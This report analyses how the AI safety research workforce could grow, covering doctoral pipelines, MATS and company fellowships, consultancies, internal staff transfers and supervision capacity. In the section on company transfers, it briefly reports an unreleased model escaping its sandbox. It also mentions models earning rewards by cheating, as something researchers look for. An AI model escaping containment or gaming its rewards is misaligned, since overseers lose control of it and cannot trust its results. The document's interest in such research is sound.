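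Physics had the sharpest boom and bust. American universities awarded 500 physics doctorates in 1955 and more than 1,500 in 1970, according to Physics Today (2018). In 1962, the American Institute of Physics' placement service had 514 jobs for 449 applicants. By 1968 it had 253 jobs for 989 applicants, and by 1971 only 53 for 1,053. These figures cover only one placement service, but other evidence also indicates a shortage of jobs. In 1969, 30% of job seekers with new physics doctorates had received no offer.

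The government had begun to cut research spending as the economy weakened, but many students were already working toward doctorates. People who received a physics doctorate in 1970 had typically started graduate school around 1964, when employers were still competing for physicists. A report from 1964 had predicted a crisis in American physics by 1970. According to a history from Optica, the optics society, the crisis that had come by then was a shortage of jobs, not of physicists. The number of doctorates awarded in all subjects kept rising until 1973 and did not reach that level again until 1989. Economists call this kind of overshoot a cobweb cycle.

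Many of the surplus physicists waited in temporary research posts. The share of new physics doctoral graduates who became postdoctoral fellows rose from 28% in 1967 to 47% in 1969, and Physics Today (1970) suggested that departments might be keeping their own graduates on as an emergency measure. Participants in a workshop summarized in the National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000) noted that postdoctoral researchers are a reserve that employers can draw on immediately when demand rises, until it runs out. They also warned that research grants create demand for graduate students as cheap project staff, and that this demand has little to do with how many jobs there will be for people with doctorates.

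### Computer science and its missing teachers

American computer science departments restricted admission in the 1980s and again in the 2010s because they could not find enough people to teach. Some required higher grades from students who wanted to major in the subject, and others limited the number of places. Teaching capacity was the main constraint, because employers wanted the graduates and, unlike the medical schools, the departments faced no legal or financial cap on a later stage of training.

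Student demand can rise within a year or two, but a new professor usually needs a doctorate, which takes much longer. The median time from starting graduate school to receiving a computing doctorate was 7.7 years for 1984 graduates and 7.4 years for 2014 graduates, according to NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. If a department's classes filled up in 2010 and it responded by admitting more doctoral students, most of them would not have been ready to teach until about 2017.

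The boom that attracts students also makes teachers harder to keep. Companies compete with universities for a small group of people with doctorates, and usually pay more. Each one who leaves for industry adds one person to the workforce, but would have taught dozens of future programmers every year. Funding more student places does little to fix this. Universities have to make teaching attractive enough to people who already have doctorates, or hire lecturers without them.

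### What doctorates could add to AI safety

Doctorates still take a long time. The NCSES figures for 2024, in median years, are:

| Field | From start of doctoral programme | From start of graduate school | From bachelor's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information sciences | 5.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 5.3 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Engineering | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| All fields | 5.7 | 7.3 | 8.6 |

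Some of the difference between the columns is time spent on an earlier master's degree or in a job. The medians also leave out everyone who left without finishing. For comparison, an American physician is scheduled to spend four years in medical school and three to seven in residency, so without breaks, specialist practice begins 7 to 11 years after a bachelor's degree.

Suppose a donor pays for 100 extra doctoral places a year in AI safety, and the first students start one year after the decision. Of every 100 students, 30 leave after two years, 35 finish after five years and 35 finish after six. These finishing times are close to the median for computing.

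| Years after the decision | Doctorates completed | Students past their second year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 70 |
| 6 | 35 | 245 |
| 10 | 315 | 245 |

After three years the programme has produced no graduates. It may have made the pool slightly smaller, since some of the students would otherwise have gone straight into safety jobs. But the 70 students who have finished their second year can do useful research, and no law makes them wait until they graduate, which is the main difference from medicine. Even after six years, nearly all of the benefit comes from students.

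If the workforce started at 900 technical FTEs, the midpoint of the 2025 range of 600 to 1,200, and kept growing at the 21% a year that McAleese estimated, it would have about 6,000 people after ten years. All the programme's graduates and senior students together would equal less than a tenth of that, though their total looks large beside the 2025 figure. A larger programme would add more people, but it would also need more supervisors. The one in the example already has about 450 students by then, so if each professor supervises five, it needs 90 professors who know the subject. Most of them would have to come from the same small pool of experienced researchers that the rest of the field is trying to hire. A professor can train many successors, but only over decades.

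Headcount could still understate the value of doctorates. Zurek's review found plenty of junior researchers but too few experienced ones, and someone with six years of research experience is closer to being able to lead a project than someone who has finished a fellowship of a few months. Even so, by year ten the programme's first graduates would have only four years of experience after their doctorates.

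Funding people who are already doctoral students could add researchers sooner. Participants in the National Research Council's workshop expected shortages to be brief in fields where students can easily change their research topic. A third-year doctoral student in machine learning who switches to interpretability could graduate within about three years and publish on it well before that. Shorter degrees would help too. British doctorates usually take three to four years, so new places in Britain could produce their first graduates about two years earlier than new places in the United States.

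Funding new doctoral places also means guessing what the field will need when the students finish, and the physicists who started in 1964 guessed wrong about a similar question. Students who enter an American programme in 2027 will mostly graduate in 2032 or 2033. A donor who expects the most important work on AI safety to happen before then has little reason to pay for these places, except for the research the students do during their doctorates.

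## Short training and transfers from other fields

A donor who can't wait six years for new doctorates can look for people who already have most of the skills and teach them the rest. The town with 40 swimming teachers, for example, has 160 other sports coaches. Suppose a quarter of them swim well enough to teach swimming, and a quarter of those would like to switch. A short course gives the town ten more swimming teachers, who already know how to plan a lesson and manage a group of children. The council reaches its target of 50 within months. The target doesn't rise, because each transfer adds a swimming teacher and removes a football or tennis coach.

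The size of the donor pool, the overlap of skills and people's willingness to move all limit this method, and they are the three factors in the calculation (160 × ¼ × ¼). A large donor pool supplies few recruits if hardly anyone in it has the right skills or wants to leave. The ten coaches can switch only once, so next year the council will find only people who have since learned to swim well or changed their minds about moving.

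Transfers can still make a small specialty grow very fast. If the specialty makes up a share s of its field, and a fraction m of everyone else in the field moves into it in a year, these moves alone make it grow by

m × (1 − s)/s

A specialty that makes up 2% of its field grows by 49% if 1% of the people in the rest of the field join it. At the same transfer rate, a specialty that makes up 6% of the field grows by only 16%.

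### Disease detectives

In 1951, during the Korean War, American officials feared a biological attack and had few epidemiologists who could investigate one. Alexander Langmuir, chief epidemiologist at what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, responded by founding the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS). The first class had 23 members, almost all of them physicians. They took a few weeks of classes in epidemiology and statistics, then spent the rest of their two years doing paid work on real outbreaks under experienced epidemiologists. In 1955, EIS officers helped trace a cluster of polio cases to faulty vaccine from one manufacturer.

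The EIS could train people this quickly because medical schools and hospitals had already given them most of the training they needed. It could also recruit from some 200,000 physicians in the country. Persuading young doctors to join was easier than usual because they faced the draft and two years in the EIS counted as military service, an incentive few other fields can offer.

Other countries copied the two-year apprenticeship. Canada started a programme in 1975 and Thailand in 1980. By the early 2020s, more than 80 countries had taken part in what are now called field epidemiology training programmes. Many have added shorter courses, including one of about three months for local health workers, who keep their jobs while they train.

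The Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of governments founded in 2014, set a target of one trained field epidemiologist per 200,000 people. The World Health Organization then used this target to evaluate how well countries were prepared for epidemics. Meeting it would take about 350 epidemiologists in Thailand, which has about 70 million people, and about 40,000 worldwide.

After four decades, the programmes had roughly 20,000 graduates, many of whom had taken only the short course. Even if all of them were still working, they would meet only half of the world target, although the target also allows people with equivalent training from elsewhere, whom this count leaves out. Africa was further behind. Around 2020, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the continent had about 1,900 epidemiologists and needed 6,000, although the first African programmes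 had started in the 1990s.

Small classes explain much of this. A country of 50 million people needs 250 field epidemiologists. If it starts with none, trains 12 a year and loses 3% of its workforce each year, it reaches that target after 32 years. If it loses 5% a year, it never does, because the workforce levels off at 240. A two-year course shortens the wait for the first graduates, but class size and attrition determine when, or whether, a country has enough.

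### How MATS chooses its fellows

AI safety has a shorter apprenticeship of the same kind, the research fellowship. One of the best documented is Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security (MATS), which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the applicants for summer 2026 through the selection process:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
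|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then graded the rest against set criteria, and this step eliminated about 60% of them. The remaining 804 applicants applied to particular mentors, who tested or interviewed many of them and ranked the ones they wanted.

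For its empirical track, which received the most applications, MATS bases 50% of the grade on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. The technical execution score is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS adjusts the research score for how close the applicant's experience is to the mentors' work. The score counts in full if the experience is directly relevant, but is multiplied by 0.85 for an adjacent field and by 0.6 for a distant one.

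The adjustment lowers the scores of applicants whose background has little overlap with the subject. If every component has a maximum of 100, a biologist with full marks in everything gets 80 when MATS classes biology as distant, the same total as a machine-learning researcher with 60 for research skills and full marks elsewhere. This seems reasonable for a programme that lasts a few months, since the biologist would have to spend some of that time learning the subject.

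About 6.4% of applicants who chose the empirical track received an offer, compared with 5.2% for theory, 3.8% for policy and strategy, and 2.2% for computing infrastructure. Applicants who chose two tracks are counted in both.

It is hard to tell how many capable people MATS turned away. The mentors ranked 63 applicants who went on a waiting list, so the cohort could have been 50% larger and still included only people the mentors had ranked. Many more applicants may have been capable, since a mentor with room for one or two fellows has little reason to rank twenty. Mentors' time limits the number of places much more than the number of applicants does.

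Applications for the autumn 2026 MATS fellowship closed on 7 June, and the fellowship ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. According to MATS, more than 80% of fellows then receive an extension of 6 to 12 months. A typical fellow therefore finishes 12 to 18 months after applying and does supervised research for most of that time. The doctoral students in the earlier example took much longer, six or seven years from the decision to fund them, although some MATS fellows will already have spent years in graduate school.

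### Where the fellows go

MATS reported in the advertisement for its autumn programme that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. MATS didn't explain there whom it asked or how it counted people who didn't answer.

A separate MATS analysis describes an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents, fewer than a quarter of the 527 alumni MATS counted by the following spring. Participation was voluntary, and MATS warns that respondents were mostly engaged and successful. If the 80% comes from this survey or a similar one, the true share is probably lower, because alumni who have left the field have less reason to reply.

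The survey's employment figures are too unclear to settle the question. The table of results covers 106 respondents and implies that about 95% worked at AI safety organisations and about 81% at leading AI companies. If so, at least three quarters were in both groups, which is hard to believe unless the categories overlap heavily or include past jobs. The accompanying text gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50 to 80% or more.

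Even a perfect count of alumni wouldn't measure the fellowship's effect, because many of them would have entered AI safety without it. MATS accepts about one applicant in 18, and selects for research ability and interest in the subject. Suppose 101 of the 126 people with offers (80%) enter the field, but half of them would have done so anyway. The fellowship then adds only about 50 people. A better estimate would compare the fellows with the 63 people on the waiting list, whom mentors also rated highly. It would still be somewhat inaccurate, because the fellows ranked higher on average and some people on the list would join other fellowships.

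The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was greater research or technical skill (32 mentions). Others included a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). All of these help a person get a job, but only greater skill clearly makes them better at it. If two equally able applicants compete for one job, a mentor's reference may decide who gets it without adding anyone to the field. References are more valuable to the field when employers would otherwise leave the job empty because they can't tell who is good.

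### Fellowships at AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI run their own fellowships. Business Today and Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describe the terms, which the table compares with those of MATS.

| | MATS, autumn 2026 | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks, usually extended by 6 to 12 months | 4 months | Just under 5 months |
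| Pay | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week in the United States | A monthly stipend |
| Computing | $8,000 a month | About $15,000 a month | Computing support and credits for OpenAI's models |
| Mentors | Researchers from several companies and nonprofits | Anthropic researchers | OpenAI staff |

Anthropic pays its American fellows about $16,700 a month, more than three times the MATS stipend of about $5,000, though MATS also covers living costs. The difference matters most to people who would have to leave a well-paid job. A software engineer with a mortgage may turn down a stipend that might satisfy a recent graduate.

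Fellows in Anthropic's programme mainly use openly available models and public interfaces, and those in OpenAI's have no access to internal systems. They can learn to design and run experiments, but those the company later hires still have to learn its private tools and models. Business Today reported that 25% to 50% of fellows in Anthropic's earlier cohorts received job offers, with no guarantee of offers for later cohorts. Not all of Anthropic's fellows add to the pool of safety researchers, because the programme now also has tracks in reinforcement learning, the performance of machine-learning systems, and economics.

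The spring 2026 forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year included no list of programmes and no explanation of its method. MATS, with three cohorts of about 120, would account for about 360 of those people. Reaching the total would take the equivalent of another 14 to 18 cohorts of that size. This is possible if the forecast counts many small, part-time or remote programmes, which probably prepare people less well for a research job.

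These numbers are hard to reconcile with the growth of the field. A pool of 900 technical FTEs that grows by 21% a year and loses 10% needs about 280 entrants a year. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found technical safety jobs, there would be 1,600 entrants. Either the pool is growing far faster in 2026 than it did before, or most fellows do something else afterwards. Some go back to university, some work on policy, and some take another fellowship, which would also count them twice. The forecast is better evidence of how many people want to enter the field than of how many actually enter it.

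### Researchers inside consultancies

Companies that sell IT services employ millions of people, some of whom could do safety research under contract without changing employer. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tried to count them in *How much technical talent is there?* They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning consultancy, with about 3.27 million employees in total. Their central estimate was 1,121 people with strong technical skills in machine-learning research (80% interval 252 to 3,165).

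That is about one employee in 2,900, so the total size of this donor pool means very little. About half of the estimated researchers worked at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees. They made up 1.7% of staff at firms with 100 to 999 employees, but their share rounded to zero at the 20 largest companies. The method detected no researchers at 126 of the 403 firms.

Schons and colleagues sorted LinkedIn profiles with keyword filters and language models. To check the method, they had two people rate 585 profiles by hand. The final version accepted 79% of the profiles that the reviewers had accepted and rejected 92.6% of the others. That accuracy is respectable for a few hundred profiles but too low for millions. If there really are 1,121 such researchers among 3.27 million employees, a filter this accurate would find about 890 of them and wrongly include about 242,000 other people.

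A statistical model corrects for these errors, but its results depend heavily on a starting assumption about how common such researchers are at each type of company. Using the assumptions chosen for consultancies and only keyword data, the model estimated that nine of 2,000 Anthropic employees were machine-learning researchers. The true figure for the consultancies could easily lie outside the 80% interval, particularly for the giant firms, where the data were sparsest.

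The practical test is more convincing. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, 57 of which were not on their list of consultancies. Twenty applied, and eight did a three-day trial in July and August 2025. These companies had to take an unlearning method, which removes dangerous knowledge from a model, extend it to work in several steps, and build it into existing test software. Three scored above 90% and received a recommendation, two received a conditional recommendation, and three failed.

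Five of the eight consultancies passed, but the others might not do as well or as badly, because most of the companies approached never applied. The three top scores do show that a funder can get competent machine-learning work at short notice, for between nothing and $350 an hour. Agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 30 to 40% on the same task, but both models are now more than a year old, and newer agents may already compete with consultants for such work.

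Hiring consultancies gets around people's reluctance to leave their jobs, but it doesn't supply research direction. Even the best consultancies wanted an outside expert, such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and lead the research. Small firms also had little spare capacity, and large ones wanted contracts above a minimum size. A consultancy can therefore help an experienced researcher who has more ideas than staff.

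### Experienced people who want to move

Junior researchers can prove themselves through a fellowship, but people in mid-career often have a harder time getting in, even though they have more to offer. In interviews, thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy described moving into AI safety as their most complicated career change. At least three people in the same series of interviews had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt the move while supporting families.

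One senior candidate for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Other applicants never learned why an organisation had rejected them, so they couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill or had described their experience in the wrong terms. Some organisations said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire.

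Employers had reasons to be careful. One received 670 applications for a single post. Recruiters met candidates who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs. At one organisation, people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate whose background seemed a poorer match did very well.

Moving into AI safety is hard partly because employers and applicants from other fields don't recognise the same credentials. The EIS recruited physicians, whose degree and licence meant much the same to everyone. AI safety organisations often look for signs that applicants know their community, such as attending its events, joining its programmes and using its vocabulary. A product manager with ten years' experience shows none of these at first and may not know that they matter. One public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience, most of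 it in government, heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. But some government work requires flexibility, such as investigating outbreaks, where staff often have to act before they know what is making people sick.

The move is probably easier than these interviews suggest. Most of the career changers came forward after an earlier article about the field's hiring problems, so people who had moved easily had less reason to take part. Many of those interviewed were also looking for jobs in operations, policy or communications. A machine-learning engineer can demonstrate the relevant skill in a three-day test, which is much harder for a manager or a lawyer.

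Willingness limits transfers among technical people too. An established scientist who changes subject loses some of the value of past work, and many will do so only for a large reward. Moving later in a career also means accepting supervision from people who may be younger and have less experience outside AI safety.

### Moving staff inside AI companies

AI companies can avoid most of these obstacles by reassigning their own employees, whose abilities they already know. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive dated 30 November 2026, proposed new AI laws and described steps the company had taken voluntarily. Two press reports on the essay cover the staffing changes.

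Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. They came mainly from pre-training, which trains the basic model on large amounts of data; reinforcement learning, which trains it further by rewarding good results; and inference, which runs the finished model. According to Mathur, the company was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, also gives the figure of more than 100 but describes the move as a plan.

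This is a large transfer for such a small field. Glass.ai found 119 people working on safety at Anthropic in March, so the two moves together could roughly double that number. The second move alone is nearly as large as a MATS cohort, and it needs no stipends or admissions process. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is using the time to make these changes.

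Transferred staff also have an advantage over fellows because they already know the company's models and internal tools. A reinforcement-learning engineer who has spent two years rewarding a model for correct code can soon start looking for cases where it earned the reward by cheating. Other transfers need more retraining. Someone who makes models run faster may be excellent at building a monitoring system but not know which experiments would reveal deception.

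It is unclear how many of the 100 people will do technical safety research. The new projects include protecting the company's models from theft, and Mathur reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and is replacing outside software with its own. Much of this work is ordinary computer security. If half of the 100 people did technical safety research, they would add about 6% to a pool of 900.

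The gain may also be temporary, because Anthropic could return people to their old teams when pre-training starts, and neither press report gives the length of the assignments. The company can't repeat the move many times either. Amodei called the people being reassigned a substantial fraction of the technical staff, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*, a summary of a Breitbart article.

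The evidence on OpenAI is thinner. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused its frontier training in August 2026 and shifted resources towards safety, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. "Resources" could mean computing power as well as people. HeadTopics states that OpenAI reassigned staff to security, safety and alignment, but doesn't say how many. It also reports that, according to OpenAI's chief research officer, 5 to 10% of computing power had moved from training new models to safety work.

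Reassigning a company's own staff to safety research takes skilled people away from building more capable models, whereas hiring from a university or a consultancy doesn't. That loss to the company limits how many people managers will release while their competitors keep building. A donor worried about the speed of AI development might see it as a benefit, but can't order such a transfer.

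## How many newcomers experienced people can supervise

Engineers who transfer into AI safety and fellows who have just finished a doctorate both need someone experienced to help them choose problems and check their results. Supervision capacity is the number of newcomers that experienced people can guide without loss of quality. A shortage of it can hold back a field even when there is plenty of money and applicants.

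### What a supervisor supplies

Courses can teach someone to train a model or run a statistical test, but they rarely teach which question is worth six months of work. A newcomer to interpretability who wants to build a lie detector for language models might spend those six months perfecting it on one kind of lie. A supervisor who has watched similar detectors fail would tell her in the first week to try it on a second kind. Researchers call this judgement research taste. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people can use it without being able to write it down, so newcomers learn it by working alongside someone who has it. Brian Uzzi, who studies scientific careers at Northwestern University, thinks tacit knowledge passes best face to face, according to the university's business school publication, Kellogg Insight.

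Supervisors also give feedback during the work and, afterwards, a reference that employers trust. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects to one large group of MATS fellows at the start, and the fellows try some out for about a week before stating their preferences. MATS fellows can then expect at least an hour a week with their mentor.

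A good mentor's contribution is hard to measure because good mentors attract good students. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to address this by comparing mentors matched on 11 attributes, including discipline, citations and number of students. In each matched group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. The winner's students who had graduated before the prize were 5.2 times as likely as the other mentors' students to win prizes of their own, or 2.1 times as likely after adjustment for other differences.

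Fame doesn't easily explain this result, because both sets of students found first jobs at similar universities, and for about ten years the students of future prizewinners were cited less than the others. But Ma and colleagues matched the mentors, not the students, so some mentors may have been better at spotting original people. Students did best when they chose topics unlike their mentor's and wrote few of their papers with their mentor, which suggests that they had learned judgement as well as a subject.

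Supervision seems to stay valuable long after the first research project. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to later success than doctoral supervisors did (*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, 2018). Junior researchers will therefore probably still need supervision after a fellowship of a few months.

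### How fast a pool of supervisors can grow

Suppose each senior researcher guides k juniors at a time, and each junior takes t years to become senior. A fraction r of them stay in the field, and a fraction d of seniors leave each year. The pool of seniors then grows each year by about

r × k / t − d

If each senior supervises two juniors at a time and training takes three years, each senior produces two new seniors every three years, or 0.67 a year. If 80% of the new seniors stay, that falls to 0.53, and if 10% of existing seniors leave each year, the number of seniors grows by 43% a year. The table compares this with a slower case, and the inputs to both are invented.

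| | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors per senior (k) | 2 | 1 |
| Share who stay (r) | 80% | 80% |
| Years to become senior (t) | 3 | 4 |
| Seniors who leave each year (d) | 10% | 10% |
| Growth a year | 43% | 10% |
| Years to grow tenfold | 5.3 | 23 |
| Years to grow tenfold if everyone trains for exactly t years | 9 | 32 |

The times assume continuous growth, so tenfold growth takes ln 10 divided by the growth rate. The simple formula assumes that if training lasts three years, one junior in three finishes each year. In a growing field, fewer than a third are ready to finish because most juniors arrived recently, and the last row corrects for this. The simple formula therefore gives an upper limit on growth from training, and it overestimates that growth most when the field is growing fast. It also leaves out experienced people who transfer from elsewhere.

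The number of juniors per senior (k) and the length of training (t) matter most, because the other two inputs have little room to improve. In the faster case, keeping every junior would raise growth from 43% to only 57%, and keeping every senior would raise it to 53%. Doubling k or halving t would raise it to 97%. After the correction for training time, halving t has the larger effect, because new seniors start to supervise sooner. It cuts the time to tenfold growth from nine years to four, while doubling k cuts it to between five and six.

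Nobody seems to have measured any of these inputs for AI safety as a whole, but MATS offers some hints about k. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, or about three fellows per mentor. By summer 2026, the ratio was 1.2. Mentors differ widely from these averages. For example, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows over the years. The ratios also describe placements of about three months, not the whole path to seniority.

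MATS's figure of 80% counts alumni who work in AI safety or security at any level, so r, the share who go on to supervise others, must be lower. The time it takes to become senior matters most and is the hardest to measure, because employers have no common definition of a senior researcher.

### Larger groups lose more people

A field can't raise k freely, because juniors in larger groups are less likely to become supervisors themselves. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) used records of 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics to compare students from the largest quarter of groups with students from the smallest quarter. Group size was the number of people a mentor trained in the five years before and after each student's graduation. Students "survived" if they mentored at least one person within 25 years,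 which is close to what r means in the formula.

Among people who graduated in the 1990s, survival was 30 to 40% lower for those from large groups. If survival is 35% lower in a group twice as large, doubling k produces only 1.3 times as many future mentors, and the group loses far more people on the way.

Among students who stayed in academia, those from large groups had more citations than those from small ones. Xing and colleagues suspect that the mentor's attention explains this. In large groups, the students who stayed had written more papers with their mentor than those who left, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference. But mentors may have given more time to students who already looked promising. NERDS (2025), a Copenhagen research group that took part in the study, reports that the final version found that students from large groups were less likely to stay in academia,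 across universities of different prestige.

The definition of survival may make the loss look larger than it is. Someone who leaves a famous laboratory to lead a company's research team can count as a dropout if nobody records the people they train. This matters for AI safety because companies employ many of the researchers.

### Professors who train eight successors

American engineering professors train many more people than universities need to replace them. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, calculated that an engineering professor produces 7.8 PhD graduates over a career. They called this figure the professor's basic reproduction number, a term epidemiologists use for the number of people one patient infects. If the number of professors stays constant, only one in 7.8 graduates, or 12.8%, can get a professor's post.

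Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021. They divided each year's PhD graduates by the number of tenured and tenure-track professors, then multiplied by an average career of 20 years. By this estimate, each professor produced an average of 8.1 PhD graduates over a career. A graduate's chance of a tenure-track post fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014, then settled between 11% and 12%. In computer science, about one graduate in eight could expect a post. Ghaffarzadegan, Hawley and colleagues (2014), in *A Note on PhD Population Growth in Biomedical Sciences*, estimated one tenure-track position for every 6.3 biomedical PhD graduates.

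In these fields, the number of senior people is limited by available posts rather than by supervision. A professor who trains 7.8 people over 20 years produces 0.39 graduates a year, while about 5% of professors retire each year. If universities created a post for every graduate, the number of professors could grow by about 34% a year. If posts grew by 21% a year, which is McAleese's estimate of growth in technical AI safety, two thirds of graduates could get one. With no growth, only one in eight could. The same rate of training can therefore suit a fast-growing field but produce a large surplus once growth stops.

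The reproduction number doesn't measure how many graduates are disappointed. As Discover pointed out, Larson and colleagues' approach assumes that every PhD graduate wants to become a professor, and many don't. The odds of becoming one are better for graduates who go on to work as postdocs. Roy and colleagues cite a finding that about a third of postdocs in the physical sciences and engineering get a tenure-track post within five or six years of their doctorate.

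### What employers told MATS

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them in technical AI safety. Interviewees said that many organisations had too few senior people who could supervise others. Money for new posts didn't remove this limit, because each senior researcher could guide only a few juniors before quality suffered.

Employers therefore looked for people who needed little guidance, usually experienced researchers who could choose their own problems and be useful immediately. They relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted, because a bad hire would use up supervision that they couldn't spare. This is sensible for each employer, but it hurts the field by prolonging the shortage of senior researchers, since juniors who can't get in don't become supervisors. An employer that trains juniors pays the whole cost, and a competitor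 may then hire them.

The evidence is fairly weak. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, described the result as a synthesis of impressions, and didn't count how many interviewees expressed each view. One person conducted all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. Managers may also find it easier to blame a lack of supervisors than to admit that they doubt the applicants.

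MATS trains and places junior researchers and asks for donations, so it benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs. It has less reason to exaggerate how few juniors employers can absorb, so that finding is more credible. Zurek's review reached a similar conclusion about senior researchers, but it drew on published material of this kind and may not be independent support.

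### Research managers

MATS employs research managers to make better use of its mentors' time. The managers meet most fellows and mentors every week, help plan projects and notice when someone is stuck. According to an earlier MATS report, mentors often have only one or two hours a week to discuss the technical side of fellows' research, so it helps if fellows arrive knowing what to ask.

Daniel Filan, a senior research manager, wrote in a MATS recruitment post that fellows estimate they get 18% more done because of research management. At about six fellows per manager, this adds slightly more than one fellow's work (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). Filan thought it plausible, but not obvious, that one could take these numbers at face value.

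An earlier survey suggests a smaller benefit. In summer 2023, when MATS offered a more limited coaching service, fellows estimated that it had gained them an average of 22 productive hours. They valued the help at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750, so a few high answers account for much of the average. Both estimates depend on fellows guessing how they would have done without help.

Neither estimate shows that a research manager's help lets a mentor guide more people, which is what would raise k. The growth of MATS suggests otherwise, because it came from recruiting more mentors rather than giving each mentor more fellows. Between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, the number of mentors grew fivefold while the number of fellows only doubled. Some of the newer mentors share projects, so fellows may get less individual attention than the ratio implies.

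Research management can also keep people in the field who would otherwise leave it. Filan did a doctorate in AI, decided against a research career, and found a job in research management that uses the training. Such people may be easier to recruit than senior researchers, though the job requires research experience.

### Longer placements

Some employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Longer placements would give employers more evidence and juniors more practice. MATS already offers longer placements through its extension, which has about 80 fellows per six-month cohort, according to its job advertisement *Extension Program Manager* (2026). In a fundraising post, Ryan Kidd of MATS described plans for a residency of one to two years.

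Results from the extension are encouraging but hard to interpret. MATS reports that of 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension, 75% published research, including blog posts and code, and 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. A third were doing independent research, so full-time work probably didn't always mean a job with an employer. MATS also selects promising fellows for the extension, so they might have done well without it.

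Longer placements use more of mentors' scarce time per fellow. A mentor who can supervise two fellows at once can take eight a year for three months each, or two for the whole year. If fellows get no supervision elsewhere, year-long placements produce more senior researchers only if they make each fellow more than four times as likely to become one as a three-month placement would. That is possible, since three months of research may lead nowhere without further guidance, but nobody has tested it.

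Other employers wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but reduce research output. The trials could help an employer find someone who already needs little supervision, but would do little to train the other candidates.

### Group supervision

Five fellows who each meet a mentor for an hour a week take up five hours of the mentor's time, while a joint meeting might take one or two. Several MATS mentors hold group meetings. Arthur Conmy, who supervises interpretability research, holds one for an hour each week and arranges individual meetings when problems arise. Group meetings probably work best when the fellows study related problems and can learn from one another's mistakes.

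Fellows seem to learn a lot from each other. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 82% of the 72 alumni who replied called their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and they may have valued their peers more as friends or contacts than as teachers. Mentors with little time or experience generally provided less value, which is a reason not to address the shortage by asking fairly new researchers to supervise.

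Some evidence also supports sharing students between supervisors. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields and found that PhD students benefited from having several supervisors. Students whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to train many people later, but also more likely to train nobody. Sharing students doesn't save time if every supervisor attends every meeting, though it can help a student whose main supervisor is busy.

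*Collaborative mentoring for effective medical research groups* describes an anatomy group that combines both arrangements by assigning two to four mentors to each subgroup of 8 to 12 students. The group reports 16 years of output, including 14 papers in the first ten months of 2019, though its mentors aren't paid directly for this work. Group supervision can evidently last, but without a comparison group we can't know whether these students learned as much as they would have with individual supervision.

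### Headcount rules

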